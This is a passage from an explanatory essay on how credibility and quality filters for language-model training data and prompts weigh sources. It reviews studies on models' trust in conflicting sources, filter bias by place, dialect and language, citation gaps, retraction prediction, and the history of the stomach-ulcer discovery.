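| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

Models that reasoned before answering (all those in the table except GPT-4o) usually chose the better source when two disagreed. But almost every model repeated the bad source when it had no other, even though the models could identify which sources were trustworthy. In one case, Gemini's reasoning identified fan fiction as creative writing rather than a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

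A failure on the first task isn't always harmful, since a user might want to know what a doubtful source claims, as long as the answer identifies the source. The models are from mid-2025 or earlier, and better reasoning has probably improved the results since then. But real articles were harder. When a Reuters article disagreed with one from an unreliable site, Gemini failed 24% of the time, perhaps because both read like ordinary news.

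Newer studies have conflicting results on how much sources matter. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents in a prompt conflict, models clearly prefer sources with a better reputation, even when they have the option not to answer. But the preferences models state differ considerably from the ones they act on. The study also proposes further training to stop repetition from influencing the model's choice, which would be useful if several web pages copied the same error.

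*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers in response to a source, and how this correlated with the source's reliability and popularity. The correlation was 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity, so models hardly took the source into account, and the slight preference they showed was more for popular sources. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at using reliability.

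Models judge sources imperfectly. Their own ratings correlated at 0.41 with the study's reference ratings. When a prompt made the models rate each source before answering, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the reference ratings. Supplying accurate ratings might therefore help, if models used them properly.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They added a hint that some source thought a particular answer was right, and in one experiment they stated how accurate the source was. With four choices, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

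3r / (1 − r)

If a source is right half the time, its hint should triple the odds of the answer it suggests. A source that is right 25% of the time is no more accurate than guessing, so its hint should leave the odds unchanged. If a source is never right, its hint should reduce the odds to zero.

In small versions of Qwen and Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, the odds of the suggested answer rose substantially even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%. A warning not to trust the source weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Larger models may well do better. The small models did move away from an answer when they were told it was wrong, so a chatbot's developer might get better results by telling the model which claim is false than by giving the source a low score.

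## Whether credibility signals favour established institutions

A credibility signal may favour established sources because they are more accurate or because of institutional bias.

### A test for institutional bias

To test a filter for this bias, an auditor can set aside the inaccurate texts and compare two probabilities:

P(kept | accurate, established source) and P(kept | accurate, other source)

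A credibility filter does not favour established institutions if it keeps the same share of accurate texts from them as from other sources. Suppose a collection has 1,000 accurate texts from established sources and 1,000 from others, and a filter keeps 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. That leaves 900 and 600, so an even split becomes 60 to 40. Applying a second filter with the same rates to the remaining texts would make the split 69 to 31.

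A 60 to 40 split can also arise without any bias. Suppose each group publishes 1,000 texts, with 900 accurate in the first group and 600 in the second, and a perfect filter keeps all the accurate texts and no others. The result is again 900 to 600, but this time an accurate text has the same chance of being kept in either group. Judging whether a filter is biased therefore requires knowing which texts were accurate, because the make-up of the filtered corpus can be the same either way.

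That judgement must also be independent of the institutions involved. Suppose 600 outside texts are accurate, but the checkers recognise only 400 of them because they accept a claim only if an established source has reported it. A filter that relies on the same sources keeps only those 400. The auditor would calculate that the filter kept 100% of the accurate outside texts, when it actually kept 67%. Site ratings and public databases of facts can cause this problem when auditors use them as labels. Checking claims against original documents or data avoids it but takes much longer, and an auditor needs many checked texts. With 200 accurate texts per group and a filter that keeps about 90% of each, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 percentage points.

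No one appears to have published this full test for a pretraining corpus. Most existing evidence concerns quality classifiers, which currently affect corpora far more than credibility ratings do.

### Whose writing quality filters remove

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users upvoted. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then compared the average scores of 968 schools with data on each school and its surroundings. Their estimates imply these differences, each with the other factors held equal:

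| Difference between schools | Change in average score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 60% of local adults have degrees instead of 20% | +2.4 |
| Local homes worth four times as much | +2.0 |
| Four times as many students | +1.2 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

The first four factors add up to a difference of about 12 points between a large school in a wealthy, educated city and a small one in a poor rural area. Under GPT-3's filtering rule, a 12-point increase in a page's score, from 0.30 to 0.42, would roughly double its chance of being kept, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

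However, the measured factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Part of the gap may also come from what students write about. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The researchers didn't check whether the articles were accurate, so the study doesn't fully test whether the scores track reliability. Still, it's hard to see why a rural school's report on its own football match would be less reliable.

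The filter could still be worth its cost if it removed inaccurate text. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared its scores with three other measures of quality:

- **News.** They scored 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).
- **Exam essays.** In 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 67 points above those on the baseline question.
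- **Prize-winning books.** Among Pulitzer Prize winners, non-fiction and novels scored well, while poetry and plays scored below even amateur fan fiction.

The news result matters most because it suggests that the filter penalises some groups of writers without making the news in a corpus noticeably more reliable. The test covered so many articles that a large difference would almost certainly have shown up. However, the factuality ratings apply to whole outlets, so the test could have missed a difference between individual articles.

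Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify who ran each site and where, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. A site's topic usually made the most difference to the quality scores. The filter trained on Reddit-linked pages placed 31% of home inspectors' pages in the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages and 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got slightly lower scores.

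Some results contradict the idea that filters favour institutions. All ten filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its scores.

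Language filters had a clearer regional effect. A filter called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although an earlier filter had already identified every page as probably English. These filters can mistake local names for another language, and they penalise pages that include a translation. Pages from Asia scored lower than those from any other continent on every language filter, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

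Dialect has a similar effect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. The study's software labelled 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. These labels are unreliable, because human readers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the labelled documents they checked. Many of these were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a good filter should remove. The comparison of the 16 filters is more convincing than the counts, but it also depends on automatic labels.

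These studies show that quality scores partly reflect topic, place and dialect, none of which makes a claim true. The studies did not measure accuracy directly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that a classifier can learn to reward irrelevant features such as length, even if its builders train it on exactly the kind of text they want.

### Citations by country and language

Weighting scientific papers by citations would introduce a much larger language gap. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, examined 1.48 billion references and found that 98.89% of them pointed to documents in English. English papers made up 93.9% of publications in 1990 and 85.5% in 2023. The average English document received between 6 and 15 times as many citations as the average document in another language, depending on which of these shares is used.

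The true gap is probably smaller. Pradier and colleagues warn that one of their databases often mislabels papers in other languages as English, and that citation records are less complete for non-English papers. They also found that English-language authors don't cite English papers disproportionately, given how many there are. It would still be a mistake to treat a Portuguese paper's low citation count as evidence that its findings are weak.

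Language seems to matter even within the same journal. *Publish (in English) or perish* (2017) found that in six natural science journals that publish in English and other languages, the English articles received more citations. Authors may save English for their best work, so this doesn't prove that language caused the whole gap. Location matters too. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) found that language processing papers from the US, UK, Germany and Canada owed their high citation counts to heavy citation from other countries as well as to citation at home.

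Authors can have legitimate reasons for citing less work in languages other than English. *Citation of non-English peer review publications* points out that they may avoid a source their readers can't check. But this can delay the spread of important findings. Chinese scientists first published their discovery of the malaria drug artemisinin in Chinese journals in the 1970s. A filter based on citations from English papers would have given those articles little weight at the time, although their central claim was right.

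### Predicting retractions from reputation

The most direct evidence about reputation as a credibility signal comes from software that predicts retractions. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 biomedical articles, about a quarter of which had been retracted. The model received each article's title and abstract, along with reputation data: how often the authors and their institutions are cited, and how highly the journal ranks.

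Adding the reputation data raised the model's F1 score for predicting retraction from 66.5 to 76.2. Reputation may predict accuracy less well, because retraction rates also depend on how closely papers are scrutinised.

The researchers then looked for bias by grouping articles with similar titles and abstracts and comparing the predictions for high- and low-reputation articles in each group. They detected bias involving low-ranking journals for 46.1% of 2,192 articles, low-ranking institutions for 12.9% and little-cited authors for 7.6%. The figures for high-ranking journals, high-ranking institutions and highly cited authors were all below 1%.

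The 46.1% figure is not an error rate, because two articles can have similar abstracts while only one has fabricated data, and low-ranking journals may really publish more fabricated work. The test for this section is how often the model wrongly flags sound papers from each kind of journal, which the bias counts don't measure. Chen and colleagues describe these counts as signs of possible disparities, not proof of discrimination.

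They also tried to reduce the bias in five ways:

| Method | F1 score | Bias cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2 | 1,489 |
| Compare the article with related papers | 49.9 | 276 |
| Two models argue, a third decides | 73.5 | 1,035 |
| Retrain on copies with the reputation changed | 69.0 | 1,070 |
| Give less weight to arguments about reputation | 70.7 | 1,168 |
| Counter those arguments with evidence of bias | 71.3 | 1,173 |

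The debate method gives the best compromise, since it removes 30% of the detected cases and lowers the score by less than 3 points. But the reduction comes entirely from cases involving journals. Cases involving low-ranking institutions rose from 282 to 348, and those involving little-cited authors rose from 166 to 198. A corpus builder who looked only at the total would miss these increases. Leaving out the reputation data gives a score of 66.5, so debate keeps most of the benefit of that data, along with most of the detected bias.

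### How models rank sources

Language models already treat sources differently, even without a credibility score. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people, places and sources were all fictional, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

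Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so popularity mattered as well as official standing. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

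Favouring established institutions isn't necessarily bias, since a civil registry is probably a more reliable source on someone's nationality than a stranger online. But a fictional newspaper has no record of accuracy, so the advantage it gets from a large circulation must come from a general association between popularity and reliability. If a developer also gives prominent outlets extra weight in training, the two advantages could add up.

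Repetition overturned the ranking. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, all the models favoured their version over the government's, and the average preference moved by 34 percentage points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the average preference moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. When one user supplied the same table twice, it moved by 30 points. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

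Telling the models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough. Training a small Gemma model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one test and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. These results concern text in a prompt, so they don't show that repetition in pretraining works the same way.

### Two views of institutional standing

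The best argument for using institutional standing is that it provides information the text doesn't. An invented interview can read like a real one, and a corpus builder can't repeat a clinical trial. An established newspaper or journal employs people to check such things, and it loses readers, lawsuits or contributors if it is often wrong. A good reputation takes years to build, while anyone can now generate thousands of fluent pages in an afternoon. Most challenges to an expert consensus are also mistaken. If 1 in 100 is right, trusting the consensus is correct in the other 99 cases. A builder who ignored standing would discard this information and make the corpus easier to manipulate.

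The opposing argument is that institutions make the same mistakes. Their staff have similar training and rely on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When they share an error, a filter based on standing removes the texts that could correct it. Outsiders also struggle to earn standing, because attention and funding go to those who already have it. The 1 in 100 figure understates the harm of excluding them, since a single correct challenge may change the treatment of millions of patients. A model not trained on the challenge also can't reassess it when better evidence arrives.

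*Whose Facts Win?* takes a position between these two. It treats trust in institutions as generally good, but notes that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people's accounts are sometimes more credible than the official view.

### The case of stomach ulcers

In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the main cause of stomach ulcers is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on acid and stress. Marshall and Warren received a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

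The usual account of research on stomach bacteria supports critics of using institutional standing as a sign of credibility. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and for decades researchers neglected the idea that bacteria could live there. He had used a stain that doesn't reveal the kind of bacteria that do, although an earlier paper he cited had warned about the method.

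Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, challenge this account. They analysed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. There were some good reasons to abandon it: early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others had failed to reproduce their results, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. Some of the scepticism therefore came from real checking.

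Marshall and Warren were not complete outsiders either, since they worked at a large hospital and *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published their paper in 1984. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* describes great scepticism at first, then acceptance within a few years. A filter that selected prestigious journals would have kept their paper, but one that measured agreement with existing publications would probably have given it a very low score.

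The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript and a disciplinary committee fined him. Training data filtered by journal prestige would have contained none of his work. Institutional checking eventually corrected the error, but more than two decades earlier it had excluded someone with an effective treatment.

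One famous reversal can't show how often outsiders are right, because it is famous for succeeding. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* now argues, against the current consensus, that *H. pylori* doesn't cause ulcers. A rule that protected every challenge to consensus would protect this one too, despite strong evidence that eliminating the bacterium prevents ulcers from returning. A source's standing therefore seems reasonable as modest evidence when little else is known, but low standing is a poor reason to remove a paper that presents its own evidence.

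### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to act on specific negative findings instead of prestige. A dataset builder would remove a paper for fabricated data, or a site for repeatedly inventing stories, and leave unknown sources alone. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives this some indirect support. It finds that quality filters help because they discard the worst pages, not because the remaining pages resemble the chosen examples of good text. Open corpora already block spam and adult sites this way, but apparently not retracted papers. This approach would miss most flawed papers, and which ones it caught would still depend on how closely each had been scrutinised.

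Another option is to calibrate scores within each language and region, for example by comparing a Portuguese paper's citations only with those of other Portuguese papers in its field. The Scientist's *How English-Centric Metrics Distort Global Scientific Productivity* reports a study that shows why this matters. Several groups of researchers seemed less productive when the study counted only English publications than when it included other languages.

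Calibration can overcorrect if it keeps the same share of every group's texts. Suppose 90% of one region's texts are accurate and 60% of another's, and a builder keeps the best 70% of each. Even with a perfect ranking, the builder discards 20 accurate texts per 100 from the first region and keeps 10 inaccurate ones per 100 from the second. A better cut-off for each region would keep the same share of *accurate* texts, but setting it requires people who can check claims in every language. FineWeb's multilingual companion already adjusts some filters for each language, though these measure the text's form, not its accuracy.

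Using raters with opposed leanings might reduce political bias, which would also make a dispute like the one over NewsGuard less damaging. Suppose one rater wrongly flags 5% of sound left-leaning sites and 20% of sound right-leaning ones, while another does the reverse. If their errors are independent and the builder removes a site only when both flag it, the error rate falls to 1% for each side. But more bad sites would survive. If each rater catches 70% of them, the builder would remove only 49%. Two American raters could also both know little about news in Swahili. Researchers have merged ratings from several organisations, but no one appears to have used this two-rater rule to build a training corpus.

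A builder could also cap the weight of any one source. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, but the largest, the BBC and *The Guardian*, supplied only 1.5% each. A cap of 1% per site would affect five outlets and remove about 1.4% of the documents. To change the balance much, the cap would have to be close to 1,900 documents per site, the average among that top 1%.

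Caps also don't help when many sources share an error. If Radomski and colleagues are right, limiting Palmer's influence would not have saved the bacterial theory, because his colleagues already agreed with him. The closest experiment on training data is WebGraphMix, which took half of its text from poorly linked sites but didn't measure accuracy.

Finally, builders could test a filter on past reversals. They would collect papers that correctly challenged a consensus, along with failed challenges from the same years, and check which ones the filter keeps. Without the failed challenges, a filter that keeps everything would get a perfect score. Suppose there are 20 correct challenges and 200 failed ones. A filter that keeps 5 correct and 20 failed challenges distinguishes them to some extent (25% against 10%), but it loses most of the corrections. One that keeps 15 and 150 doesn't distinguish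 them at all (75% of each), but it leaves most of the corrections in the corpus for a model to learn from.

Gururangan and colleagues called for standard checks on whose text the filters exclude, but no corpus builder appears to have published a test of how its filters would have treated findings that were first doubted and later accepted. Such a test would have to use each paper's citations and ratings from the time, because papers like Marshall and Warren's 1984 study of bacteria and stomach ulcers gained their prestige only after doctors stopped doubting them.
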